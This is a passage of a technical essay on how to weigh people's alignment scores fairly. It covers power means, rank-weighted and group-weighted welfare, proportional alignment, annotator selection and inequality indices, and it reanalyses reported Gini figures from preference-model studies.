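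None of the conditions determines how far p should be below 1. Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, argue that the right function depends on the application. In mortgage lending, for instance, a bank might approve loans to disadvantaged applicants even at a somewhat higher risk of default. Two people who agree on every score in the example could still choose different models if one used p = 0.5 and the other used p = −1.

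### Can one person decide everything?

Maximin compares models only by the score of their worst-served person. Suppose one model scores 0.90 for 99 people and 0.39 for the last person, while another scores 0.40 for everyone. Under maximin the second model is better, even though 99 people lose 0.50 each and one gains only 0.01. According to Cousins, maximin follows if we accept every transfer to a worse-off person as an improvement, however much of it is lost on the way. Robert Nozick criticised Rawls's theory as too averse to risk, and Harsanyi thought it unsuitable as a basis for morality.

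Under plain maximin, a model that raised A's scores and left B's at 0.40 would count as no improvement on the original. Leximin corrects this by comparing the second-lowest scores when the lowest are tied, and so on upwards. But it still ranks the model that gives everyone 0.40 above the one that gives 99 people 0.90.

A moderate p avoids this result. At p = −1, the model that suits 99 people has a power mean of 0.89, far above 0.40. At the same p, a small transfer from someone at 0.90 to someone at 0.40 counts as an improvement only if the recipient gains at least 20% of what the other person loses. At p = 0, the recipient must gain at least 44% of that loss.

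The reply works less well when some scores are close to zero. If one person scores 0, every power mean with p at or below 0 is also 0, whatever everyone else scores. At p = −1, a score of 0.0001 for one person in a hundred brings the result below 0.01 even if the other 99 score 0.90. Values of p between 0 and 1 don't have this problem, but in the example they all rank X first. A developer who wants a power mean that ranks Y first therefore has to accept one that is very sensitive to scores near zero. One alternative is to set a floor that nobody's score may fall below and apply a milder rule above it.

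Low scores also make some of these rules hard to estimate. Cousins gives an example with two equally weighted groups in which everyone's outcome is either 0 or 1. The first group always gets 1. If the second gets 1 only one time in a hundred, the geometric mean of the two groups' average outcomes is √(1 × 0.01), or 0.1. A researcher who sampled 50 outcomes from the second group would see only zeros about 60% of the time, and would then estimate the geometric mean as 0.

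### Weights that depend on rank

Generalized Gini welfare bases the extra weight on a person's rank instead of their score. We rank people from the lowest score to the highest, give earlier ranks larger weights, and add up the weighted scores. In *Relative Priority*, the philosopher Lara Buchak defends this rule as a distinct moral view. She agrees with prioritarians that inequality is not bad in itself, but she thinks being worse off than others gives a person a stronger claim, whatever their absolute level.

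Buchak describes a convenient way to do the calculation. Everyone has at least the lowest score, so that part gets a weight of 1. Any extra that only the top share t of people receive gets a smaller weight, I(t). With I(t) = t², the version that corresponds to the ordinary Gini index of inequality, the extra that goes to the top 80% gets a weight of 0.64:

X: 0.40 + 0.64 × 0.50 = 0.72

Y: 0.70 + 0.64 × 0.08 ≈ 0.751

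Y ranks first, and one score near zero cannot determine the result by itself. If one person in a hundred scored 0 and the rest scored 0.90, the result would still be 0.88.

Rank-weighted rules also have a drawback, because people with no stake in a choice can change its outcome. Suppose the population also includes 100 people in a group C, whose scores are the same under both models. If they all score 0.10, X gets 0.255 and Y gets 0.263, so Y ranks first. If they all score 0.95, X gets 0.818 and Y gets 0.807, so X ranks first, although nothing has changed for A or B. A prioritarian would say that C should be irrelevant. Buchak can answer that C affects how badly off the members of A and B are compared with other people, which on her view determines their priority.

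### What a survey on income found

Aymeric and Magdalou (2024) tested whether level-based or rank-based weights come closer to ordinary people's judgements of income inequality. In January 2021 they surveyed 1,028 people in France, recruited to match the population by gender, age, employment status and income. Each participant answered 44 questions about an imaginary society of five people who differed only in income. In a typical question, participants chose which of two distributions was less unequal, such as (2, 6, 10, 14, 18) or (3, 6, 10, 14, 17) in thousands of euros, or answered that the two were equivalent. In 40 of the questions, the second distribution was the first with €1,000 moved from a richer person to a poorer one. The other four tested attention by offering a perfectly equal distribution as the alternative.

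Aymeric and Magdalou fitted their models only to the 448 people who answered all four test questions correctly. For each person, they fitted a level-based rule, equivalent to choosing p in the power mean, and a rank-based rule with I(t) = t^η. The rank-based rule fitted better for 71% of people with one fitting method and 68% with another. The median η was 2.23 or 2.04, depending on the method, close to the value of 2 that gives the Gini index.

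In the example, the same survey answers lead us to rank different models first, depending on which kind of rule we use to summarise them. The median p in the level-based fits was 0.69 or 0.26, and X ranks above Y at both values. With I(t) = t^η, Y ranks first whenever η is above about 1.5, and both medians of η are above that.

Many participants also rejected the transfer principle. The 448 participants agreed in 67% of answers that a transfer from the richest person to the poorest reduced inequality. When the transfer was between people in the middle, they agreed in only 39% of answers and called the distributions equivalent in 42%. Aymeric and Magdalou explain why with an example of four people who have 1, 2, 5 and 6 units. Moving a unit from the third person to the second narrows the gap between them but leaves the poorest person further behind her nearest neighbour. People might react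 similarly to a model update that helped a moderately served group but did nothing for the worst-served one.

The 70% figure may not carry over to alignment. Participants judged which distribution was less unequal, not which was better. The transfers never changed the total, so participants didn't have to decide how much average income to give up for equality, but choosing between X and Y requires that kind of decision. Aymeric and Magdalou suggest that rank matters to people because they compare their incomes with those of neighbours and colleagues. People can rarely see how well a model suits somebody else, so they may care less about their rank in alignment. A similar survey could describe how well two models serve different people and let the averages differ.

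### When a model's outputs are random

A language model's wording is usually partly random, so a person's score can vary from one response to the next. We can average each person's scores and then apply a welfare function, or apply the function to each outcome and then average the results. The order makes no difference with the ordinary mean, but it can with any rule that favours the worst off.

The coin tosses behind Harsanyi's theorem show the difference. If the prize is a score of 1, Ann and Bob each expect 0.5 from either toss, so the lowest expected score is 0.5 for both. But the split toss always leaves one of them at 0, so the average of the lowest actual score is 0 for the split toss and 0.5 for the joint toss, where they win or lose together. In general, if W is a concave welfare function, such as a power mean with p at most 1, and E stands for the average over random outcomes, then

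E[W(scores)] ≤ W(E[scores]).

Researchers disagree about which side to maximise. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues for the left side, expected welfare, because a system that is unfair on every occasion shouldn't count as fair. Its example compares the split toss with a steady policy that always gives both people slightly less than 0.5. The steady policy has higher expected welfare, because the geometric mean of every outcome of the split toss is 0. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue that only the right side, the welfare of expected scores, properly guarantees fair treatment. But Ann and Bob both expect to do slightly worse under the steady policy, so choosing it means rejecting the Pareto principle for lotteries, one of Harsanyi's premises.

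The same disagreement determines whether randomness can make a system fairer. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) measures people's utilities as expectations and finds that random decision rules bring the largest gains under egalitarian standards. If one model scores 1 for Ann and 0 for Bob, and another does the reverse, choosing between them by coin toss raises the lowest expected score from 0 to 0.5, but one of them still gets 0 every time. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) separates the same two standards for choosing where to place a facility. One uses the highest expected cost to any one person, and the other uses the expected value of the highest cost anyone actually bears. *Fair Prophets* (2026) finds that the two standards lead to sharply different allocations when a limited budget is divided before all the recipients' needs are known.

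In alignment, how much the order of calculation matters depends on how often the random draw is repeated. Someone who uses a model every day gets many separate draws, so their actual average will be close to their expected score and the order will matter little. A patient whose carer acts on a single answer gets only one draw, as does a group that has to live with one shared text. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) has a language model write statements on behalf of people who disagree, and it uses both standards. It judges a single fixed statement by the person it suits least, and a random policy for producing statements by each person's expected utility.

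## The case for weighting groups

Power means and rank-based rules give people extra weight when their scores are low. Group weighting instead sets people's weights in advance by group membership, regardless of how well the system serves them. The main proposals are to give every group equal weight, to weight each group in proportion to its population, and to give extra weight to a designated group with a special stake in the system.

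### An equal share for every group

To weight groups equally, we average the scores within each group and then average the group results. This gives 0.65 for X and 0.74 for Y, so Y ranks first. The uncorrected sample of 50 people from each group gives the same scores, but here we deliberately give each member of B extra weight.

The usual argument for equal shares is that they stop a majority from deciding everything. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) treats the majority's advantage under pooled labels as unfair in itself, because training neglects a minority's preferences even when its members agree with each other. One could also argue that a community, such as the speakers of a small language, has its own claim to a system that suits it, and that this claim is no weaker when the community is small. Federations that give each state the same number of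 senators rely on a similar idea.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, used equal group shares to choose rules for a language model. They asked a representative sample of American adults to propose rules and vote on them, and sorted the voters into two opinion groups with 708 and 386 members. They then scored each rule by multiplying the share of the first group that agreed with it by the share of the second, so both groups had the same influence despite their sizes. If we treat the scores in the example as rates of agreement, X gets 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36 and Y gets 0.78 × 0.70 ≈ 0.55. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) uses the lowest rate of agreement in any group, which applies maximin to groups instead of people.

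Equal weights can also make a model's estimates more accurate. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had language models predict how demographic groups would answer survey questions, then combined the predictions into an estimate for each country. With one of the models, the average gap between the estimates and the real survey results was 0.276 when every group counted equally and 0.284 when groups were weighted by population, probably because the predictions were worse for larger groups. This is a reason to use equal weights when correcting for a model's errors, but it has no bearing on how much each group's interests should count.

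### Redrawing the groups

Suppose we split A into four groups of 20 people and leave everyone's scores unchanged. There are now five groups, and the equal-weight average for X rises from 0.65 to (4 × 0.90 + 0.40)/5 = 0.80. Y gets 0.764, so X ranks first again. Splitting A into three groups is enough to put X ahead. Multiplying the groups' scores instead of averaging them doesn't solve the problem, because with A in four parts X gets 0.262 and Y gets 0.259.

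Whoever draws the groups can therefore decide which model wins. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, a clustering algorithm grouped people by their votes, and a different number of clusters would have changed each voter's weight. Demographic groups often overlap, since the same person can belong to one group by age, another by region and another by religion. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the usual formula for combining separate groups doesn't work for overlapping ones, because it would count some people more than once.

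Weighting groups by population avoids this problem. The result is always the ordinary mean, which counts every person equally, so X gets 0.80 however we divide the population. But then the groups make no difference to the score.

Politicians who redraw voting districts to change who wins are gerrymandering. Mori (2026), in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*, asks whether any rule for combining preferences is immune to it. He considers four conditions:

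| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Representative consistency | Sort people into blocks, find each block's overall preferences, and give those preferences to all its members. Combining the blocks must produce the same result as combining the original preferences, however we draw the blocks. |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the overall ranking. |
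| Anonymity | It makes no difference who holds which preferences. |
| Neutrality | The rule doesn't favour any option in advance. |

Mori proves that no rule meets all four conditions when people rank four or more options. If people instead have preferences over lotteries, as in Harsanyi's theorem, three options are enough for this impossibility.

Suppose Ann values option x at 1, z at 0.5 and y at 0. Bob is indifferent between them, and Carol's values are the reverse of Ann's. If we scale everyone's utility from 0 to 1 and add, the options tie. If we instead put Ann and Bob in one block, the block prefers x because Bob is indifferent. When we assign the block's preferences to both members, x wins with 2 points against 1 for y. This error arises because the block's preferences don't show that only Ann wanted x.

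This loss of information limits what the theorem implies for group-averaged alignment scores. Mori assumes that we can't compare utilities between people. If alignment scores are comparable, we can report each group's average score instead of a ranking, and the population-weighted mean is then immune to gerrymandering, as is any power mean that uses the same p within groups and between them. Rank-weighted rules can still be gerrymandered. Under the Gini version, three people with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 get an overall score of 0.28, but this falls to 0.22 if we first combine the scores of 0 and 0.5 into a group score.

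Mori's blocks count by population, which rules out equal group weights more simply than the theorem does. The theorem matters most for developers who have only comparisons or rankings from each group, such as those who rank several models separately in each country and then merge the rankings. With only two options, one rule meets all four conditions, but it declares a tie whenever people disagree, so it would not help in choosing between X and Y.

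### Influence in proportion to population

Supporters of proportional influence usually want each group to have a fair share of decisions or outputs, rather than of an average score. In a council of delegates, even votes in proportion to population may not achieve this. *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (2012) recounts Lionel Penrose's 1946 argument that if people vote yes or no independently, the chance that one vote decides a district's result shrinks with the square root of the district's size. For each person to have equal influence, a district four times as large should therefore have only twice the chance of deciding the final outcome.

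A is four times as large as B, so Penrose's square-root rule suggests weights of two thirds and one third. With these weights, Y scores 0.753 and X scores 0.733. But the argument for the rule depends on people in the same district voting independently. *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2016) describes a related result about total welfare. Square-root weights are best if preferences within each district are independent, and proportional weights are best if everyone in a district wants the same thing. In this example, everyone in A prefers X and everyone in B prefers Y, so the result supports proportional weights.

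Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, apply proportionality to a model's outputs, a goal they call population-proportional alignment. They start from the preference function P(y ≻ y′), the share of people who prefer output y to output y′. Everyone whose favourite is output k forms group k, and w_k is the group's share of the population. The model should produce each group's favourite with a probability of at least α times the group's share:

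π(k) ≥ α × w_k.

At α = 1, a favourite of 20% of people appears at least 20% of the time.

Developers who collect only comparisons can't calculate w_k exactly, because populations with different favourites can produce the same preference function, but they can find an upper limit. People whose favourite is k choose it in every comparison, so their share of the population can't be larger than the share who choose k in its worst comparison. Kim and colleagues call this limit u_k and give each output a probability of u_k divided by the sum of all the limits. This guarantees an α of at least 1 divided by that sum.

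Suppose 80 people prefer a formal answer and 20 prefer a casual one. The limits are 0.80 and 0.20, which add up to 1, so the model gives formal answers 80% of the time. Now suppose we add a second casual answer, almost identical to the first, and people are evenly split between the two. Each casual answer still gets 20% against the formal one, so the limits are 0.80, 0.20 and 0.20, which add up to 1.2. Formal answers fall to 67% and casual ones rise to 33%. Nobody draws group boundaries under this method, but whoever lists the possible answers has a similar power to change the result.

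Kim and colleagues also prove a limit on what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Whatever its members report, the probability of its favourite output can't exceed (w_k + 1)/2, where w_k is the group's share of the population, so only a group that contains everyone could reach 100%. A group with 20% of the population could reach at most 60%, and in many cases much less.

By contrast, a method that picks one winner can give a tiny majority complete control. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, RLHF without its penalty for drifting from the starting model always gives the first answer, and it switches entirely to the second if two in every hundred people change their minds. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy can beat in a majority vote, does the same. A method that always chooses an option that beats every other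 by majority can't be proportional, because the winner takes all the probability and leaves none for anyone else's favourite.

The drawback is that people get the more popular output less often. Kim and colleagues tested their proportional method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Under RLHF, people preferred the recommended film to a randomly chosen one 78% of the time, but α was 0 because some people's favourites were never recommended. The proportional method raised α to 0.49, but people preferred its recommendation to a random film 60% of the time.

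Proportional influence may also do little for a minority. If a developer used X for 80% of responses and Y for 20%, members of B would average 0.46, barely better than the 0.40 they get from X alone. The method counts only people's favourites, so Y gets no extra weight for being a reasonable compromise that is slightly worse for A and much better for B. Proportional influence is most attractive when no such compromise exists and the same minority would otherwise lose every time.

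A model can match a population's overall preferences and still misrepresent the groups within it. In an example from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, two groups of equal size choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, while a model predicts 20% and 80%. The actual and predicted averages are both 50%, so the model matches the population exactly even though it is wrong about both groups.

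### Extra weight for a designated group

Some people have more at stake in a system than others. Examples include a patient whose carer asks a model for advice and the residents of a district where police use crime forecasts. A developer might decide that these people's interests should count for more even if the system already serves them fairly well. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tutoring system designed for guided practice, which might put more weight on students who want to be led by questions than on those who want brief answers.

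In their formula, each member of the designated group counts γ times as much as anyone else. For a population of N people with a designated group of size |G|, the weights are

w_i = γ / (N + (γ − 1)|G|) for members, and 1 / (N + (γ − 1)|G|) for everyone else.

If B is the designated group and γ = 2, each member of B has a weight of 2/120 and each member of A 1/120. Y then scores 0.753 to X's 0.733, and it ranks first whenever γ is above 1.6. If we designate 20 members of A instead, X scores 0.817 to Y's 0.767. Extra weight for a group can therefore disadvantage the people served worst, which is why Ding and colleagues set it separately from the priority for low scores. If that priority is strong enough, the ranking depends only on the lowest score, and the group weights have no effect.

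Ding and colleagues use these weights to decide whose preferences to ask about. When developers can afford human labels for only some comparisons, they can have an AI model guess the rest. The guesses are more accurate for some people than for others, so the labelling budget determines whose preferences enter training accurately. Ding and colleagues prove that maximising average accuracy can leave one group poorly represented even when the budget could meet every group's minimum needs. They also prove that if the groups don't overlap and the budget can meet all their minimums, some set of group weights produces an allocation that meets them. Developers could therefore agree on a minimum for each group and then work out the weights, which may be easier to justify than choosing γ directly.

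### Weights that nobody chose

Developers set group weights when they recruit annotators, even if they never discuss them. *Whose Gold?* (2026) argues that every preference benchmark depends on who was hired to label it, and compares labels from ordinary crowdworkers with labels from experts. The two sets of labels produced the same ranking of the tested models but often disagreed on individual comparisons, which are what reward models learn from.

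A group's weight also depends on how many comparisons each member labels. Suppose all 100 people in the example are annotators, and each member of A labels 10 comparisons while each member of B labels 40. Each group contributes 800 labels, so pooling them gives A and B equal weight, although nobody chose that weighting.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) corrected for both effects in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They divided each person's contribution by the number of comparisons that person labelled, which they call "one person, one voice". They also used sortition, the lottery that chooses members of citizens' assemblies. From 1,394 annotators, they drew a panel of 145 that roughly matched American adults on seven attributes, including age, education and religion, and trained one model only on the panel's choices. For a second model, they kept everyone's labels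 but weighted each person by their chance of being drawn.

They compared these models with one trained on all the labels without weights. An AI judge ranked the models' answers by how well they followed the rules that Huang and colleagues collected from the American public. The panel model beat the unweighted model 61.8% of the time, and the model with weighted labels did so 52.0% of the time.

It's hard to tell how much of this improvement comes from better representation. When averaged over every panel the lottery could draw, the panel method's training objective is the same as the weighted method's, so representation alone doesn't explain why the panel did so much better. Sana and colleagues trained on only one panel, and another draw might have given a different result. Only 56 of the panel's 145 members were recorded as being in the United States, so the panel matched the American population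 more closely in demographics than in nationality.

### Who may set the weights

The philosopher Steve Coyne argues that the answer depends on why developers consult annotators at all. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three possible roles:

| Role of annotators | What they contribute | Who should be in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | They apply the designers' own judgement to more cases. | People who agree with the designers |
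| Evidence | They help designers find out what is true or what the public thinks. | Experts and affected people for facts about harm; a representative sample for public opinion |
| Authority | They have a right to help decide, as representatives of the public. | A random, representative sample |

OpenAI's researchers took the first approach with InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences". In that case the designers set the weights, and an unrepresentative pool of annotators is not a defect. If annotators' judgments serve as evidence of public opinion, proportional weights make sense. If they serve as evidence of harm, affected groups may deserve extra weight, because outsiders may not foresee how a decision will hurt them. If annotators have authority, proportional representation is the natural starting point, though Coyne notes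 that some people would give small minorities more than proportional influence.

Coyne argues that hired annotators have authority only if they represent the public and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. He warns that a company could advertise public input while keeping control of the result, and so appear to share responsibility for harms that remain its own. Even a representative panel may not settle who has the right to set the weights. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that demographic quotas are an imperfect substitute for people's values and may miss important viewpoints. The choice of which attributes get quotas can also favour some groups, just as drawing boundaries can.

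### Measuring whether affected people have a say

The AI Pluralism Index rates developers on how much the people affected by their systems can influence them. Mushkani (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, scores each developer from 0 to 1 in four areas (participatory governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability) and averages the results. He accepts only evidence that the public can inspect. A feedback form earns no credit, but a public consultation does if the developer publishes what it did with people's proposals. To get full marks for participation, a developer must involve people from several world regions, though the index doesn't weight regions by population.

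In the pilot, OpenAI had the highest score at 0.32, followed by Anthropic at 0.20. These averages leave out the items for which Mushkani found no evidence, which were about 60% of items for OpenAI and 72% for Anthropic. If the missing items were spread evenly over the four areas, counting them all as failures would lower OpenAI's score to about 0.13, and counting them all as successes would raise it to about 0.73, so the pilot is better evidence of what companies publish than of how they rank.

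Even with complete evidence, the index would measure governance rather than alignment, because it doesn't use anyone's individual score. A developer could consult B at length, publish a reply to every proposal and still release X. It would do better on the index than a developer that consulted nobody and released Y, even though members of B would be better off with Y.

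## The case for reporting the distribution beside or instead of one score

Every rule so far combines the example's hundred scores into one number, and whether X or Y ranks first depends on the rule. The alternative is to report how the scores vary without combining them. The blogger nmvg proposed this for AI systems in *Plural AI Data Alignment* in March 2023.

### A score for every coalition

According to nmvg, a system has many alignment scores, one for each coalition of people, and merging them into a single score requires explicitly weighting some groups' preferences against others'. The post therefore recommends treating alignment more like wealth, which can be in a few hands or spread widely. Suppose someone trains a model on records of their own behaviour to recommend things to them. The model is very aligned with that person but probably not with society. nmvg would call its alignment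 highly concentrated rather than call the model unaligned.

The score proposed in nmvg is the share of data contributors who know how their data reach the system, can reason about how a change in that flow would affect what the system can do, and can redirect or withhold their data without unreasonable burden. It doesn't measure how well the system fits people's preferences. The idea is that people with this knowledge and control will, over time, supply data to the systems they support and withhold it from the others. nmvg acknowledges that this requires competing systems to choose between. People would also need organisations to act for them, since few have time to manage their own records. nmvg expects technology companies to set the first thresholds for how much knowledge and control is enough, and academics and activists to contest them.

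Measuring control over data and measuring fit to preferences can rank groups in opposite orders. If every member of B met nmvg's thresholds and no member of A did, X would score 1 for B and 0 for A, although it suits A far better. A patient whose carer consults a model may have contributed no data, and so would not count. But the proposal to report how concentrated a system's alignment is works with any individual score, including the u_i in the example.

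### Measuring the spread

Economists usually start with the Lorenz curve, which Max Lorenz introduced in 1905 to show the concentration of wealth. We rank people from the lowest score to the highest and calculate, for each share p of the population,

L(p) = total score of the lowest-scoring share p / total score of everyone.

If everyone has the same score, the lowest fifth have a fifth of the total, the lowest half have half, and the curve is a straight diagonal. Otherwise, the curve lies below the diagonal. Under X, the lowest fifth are the members of B, who have 8 of the 80 points, so L(0.2) = 0.10. Under Y, they have 14 of the 76.4 points, so L(0.2) = 0.183. Y's curve is closer to the diagonal all the way along.

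*Why Measure Inequality?* (Kaplow, 2002) explains that if two distributions have the same total and one Lorenz curve is above the other, a series of transfers from better-off to worse-off people can turn the lower curve into the higher one. Anyone who accepts the transfer principle must then agree that the distribution with the higher curve is less unequal. But curves often cross. Suppose model Z scores 0.96 for half the population and 0.64 for the other half, so that its mean is 0.80, the same as X's. The lowest fifth have 16% of the total under Z and 10% under X, but the lowest half have 40% under Z and about 44% under X. Whether Z is more unequal than X depends on which part of the distribution we care about, and each inequality index has a choice about this built into it.

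The Gini coefficient is the average gap between two people, divided by twice the mean:

G = Σ |u_i − u_j| / (2N²μ),

where N is the number of people, μ is their mean score and the sum covers every ordered pair. It is also twice the area between the Lorenz curve and the diagonal. A small transfer between two people lowers the Gini in proportion to how many places apart they rank, whatever their scores. The coefficient is therefore most sensitive where people crowd together, usually in the middle of the distribution.

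The Atkinson index uses the power mean M_p, which is its own equally distributed equivalent:

A_ε = 1 − M_(1−ε) / μ.

The parameter ε, equal to 1 − p, is the degree of inequality aversion. As ε rises, the index depends more on the lowest scores, and as ε approaches infinity, the index approaches 1 minus the ratio of the lowest score to the mean.

The generalized entropy family covers both ends of the distribution. Its formula is

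GE_α = Σ [(u_i/μ)^α − 1] / (Nα(α − 1)),

except at α = 0, where it is the average of −ln(u_i/μ), and at α = 1, where it is the average of (u_i/μ) ln(u_i/μ). Low values of α make the index sensitive to low scores and high values make it sensitive to high ones. At α = 2 it is half the variance divided by the squared mean, and a transfer between two people a given distance apart has the same effect anywhere on the scale. For α below 1, the index ranks distributions in the same order as the Atkinson index with ε = 1 − α.

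The top-to-bottom ratio, or Kuznets ratio, divides the average score of the best-served fifth by that of the worst-served fifth. It equals 1 under perfect equality, whereas the other indices equal 0. It doesn't depend on the scores of the people in between. If the scores of 60 members of A fell from 0.90 to 0.50 under X, the ratio would still be 2.25.

| Index | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
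| Gini | 0.100 | 0.017 | 0.100 |
| Atkinson, ε = 1 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Atkinson, ε = 2 | 0.100 | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| Generalized entropy, α = 0 | 0.044 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Generalized entropy, α = 2 | 0.031 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Top fifth / bottom fifth | 2.25 | 1.11 | 1.50 |

Y is closest to equality in all six rows. X and Z have the same Gini, but X's Atkinson index with ε = 2 is two and a half times Z's, because the members of B are far below everyone else. On generalized entropy with α above about 6, Z is more unequal than X, because its best-served people are further above the mean.

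None of these indices can replace the mean, since a model that scored 0.40 for everyone would have a perfect value in every row.

### Inequality in three preference datasets

Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *From Efficiency to Equity*, applied these indices to models that predict people's preferences. They needed datasets that record who made each judgement, which ruled out several well-known ones, including Helpful and Harmless, WebGPT and Safe RLHF. They also calculated the standard deviation and the largest gap between any two people, neither of which depends on the mean. They defined every index in terms of each person's error, but their tables use accuracy for two of the datasets and squared error for the third.

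Pick-a-Pic contains over 500,000 examples in which a user typed a prompt and compared two generated images. Gowaikar and colleagues tested CLIP, a general model that matches images with text, and PickScore, a version of CLIP trained further on Pick-a-Pic. They calculated each model's accuracy for each user, first for all users and then only for those with more than 20 test comparisons. The last column below is not in the paper and is included to check the reported Ginis.

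| Model and users | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Top / bottom fifth | Gini, reported | Gini, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all users | 46.9% | 29.1 | 28.1 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| PickScore, all users | 60.0% | 29.3 | 8.1 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| CLIP, over 20 comparisons | 51.3% | 20.1 | 3.5 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| PickScore, over 20 comparisons | 65.4% | 18.5 | 2.4 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| CLIP, all new users | 51.3% | 31.3 | 26.2 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
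| PickScore, all new users | 60.0% | 30.4 | 9.3 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| CLIP, new users, over 20 | 50.7% | 18.6 | 3.2 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| PickScore, new users, over 20 | 64.2% | 17.1 | 2.1 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Removing users with few comparisons cuts PickScore's reported Gini from 0.14 to 0.08 and its top-to-bottom ratio from 8.1 to 2.4. Much of the apparent inequality among all users is probably sampling error, since someone with two test comparisons can only score 0%, 50% or 100%.

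Among users with more than 20 comparisons, the extra training raised mean accuracy by 14 points and lowered the Gini, with no sign of a trade-off between average performance and equality. But the standard deviation fell only from 20.1 to 18.5 points, so most of the fall in the Gini came from dividing a similar spread by a higher mean. The Gini also doesn't show that the lowest accuracy among these users stayed at about 3% or 4%, which we can calculate from the reported Atkinson index with unlimited ε.

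The reported Gini coefficients are about half what they should be. When scores are roughly bell-shaped, the Gini is close to the standard deviation divided by √π times the mean. For PickScore among users with more than 20 comparisons, that is 18.5 / (65.4 × 1.77) = 0.16, twice the reported 0.08. The discrepancy is similar in every row and in the tables for the other two datasets.

An unusual distribution can't fully explain the reported Gini values, because some are lower than the mean and variance of the scores allow. Two scores between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1, so the gap between them is never smaller than its own square. The Gini is therefore never smaller than the variance divided by the mean. For all new users, this minimum is 0.191 for CLIP and 0.154 for PickScore, but the reported values are 0.17 and 0.14. The paper describes the Gini as the area between the diagonal and the Lorenz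 curve, when it is twice that area, and this is the likely cause. The paper's formula is correct, so the error was probably in the calculation.

Halving every Gini doesn't change which model has the higher one, but it does affect comparisons with other work. PickScore's reported Gini among regular users is lower than model X's 0.100, but the correct value would be higher. With α = 0, the generalized entropy index is infinite if even one user has zero accuracy. Some users did, yet the paper reports 3.43 for PickScore, so the researchers must have changed or dropped the zeros.

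The second dataset, AI-EDI-Space, has far fewer people and far more judgements from each. Its 22 participants, whom researchers chose for their diversity, compared street-view images of Montreal on 35 criteria such as "refreshing" and "oppressing". Each made at least 500 comparisons, on a scale from −1 to 1. Gowaikar and colleagues tried five ways of making the model fairer:

- Min–max scaling stretches each person's ratings to fill the range from −1 to 1.
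- Normalisation gives each person's ratings the same mean and standard deviation, then fits them into the same range.
- Mehestan scaling adjusts each person's ratings by comparing them with other people's.
- User embeddings give the model extra information about who is rating.
- Contrastive loss is a change to training that pushes the model's scores for dissimilar images further apart.

None of the five made a clear difference. Mean accuracy ranged from 50.2% to 52.0% and the reported Gini from 0.009 to 0.011, with differences no larger than the variation between training runs. The Ginis were low because the model predicted poorly for everyone, with accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing between two images. On the criteria where it predicted better, inequality was higher.

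The top-to-bottom ratios for this dataset, between 1.37 and 1.40, also need careful interpretation. With normalisation, the lowest accuracy was about 7% below the mean and the highest was 6.6 points above the lowest, so the highest could be at most about 1.14 times the lowest. The paper's formula divides sums rather than averages, and a fifth of 22 people is not a whole number. Dividing the sum of five people's accuracies by the sum of four people's would give a ratio close to those reported.

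### When the Gini falls and the error rises

The Jester dataset contains people's ratings of 100 jokes from −10 to +10. Gowaikar and colleagues took people who had rated every joke and kept the 1,000 with the most diverse ratings. They trained a model to predict a rating from the text of a joke. It gives one prediction per joke, the same for everyone, so a person's error depends largely on how far their ratings are from other people's. The researchers compared three ways of rescaling the ratings before training:

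| Rescaling | Mean squared error | Standard deviation | Largest gap | Gini, reported | Top / bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 4.81 |
| Min–max | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 4.84 |
| Mehestan | 0.89 | 0.34 | 2.19 | 0.10 | 2.81 |

With Mehestan scaling, the Gini fell from 0.14 to 0.10 while the mean error more than tripled. Gowaikar, Mushkani and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of *From Efficiency to Equity*, give margins of error across five training runs. The Mehestan error varied a lot (0.886 ± 0.212) but the Gini barely varied (0.102 ± 0.001), so the drop in the Gini isn't an accident of one run. The researchers suggest that methods like Mehestan may make models fairer but somewhat less accurate.

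If the errors were on one scale, Mehestan would raise them so much that nearly everyone would be worse off than under normalisation, as in the levelling-down objection to equality. The reported Atkinson index implies that the lowest error for any person under Mehestan was about 0.29, higher than the average person's error under normalisation.

But the errors are probably not on one scale. Normalisation and min–max scaling both keep ratings between −1 and 1, while Mehestan's results have no fixed range. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) describes how Mehestan first stretches each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1, then multiplies them by one number and shifts them by another, choosing both by comparison with other people's ratings. To choose Ann's multiplier, it looks at pairs of jokes to which Ann and Bob each gave two different ratings. For each pair, it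 divides the gap between Bob's ratings by the gap between Ann's, and then it averages these ratios. It combines the averages from everyone comparable with Ann.

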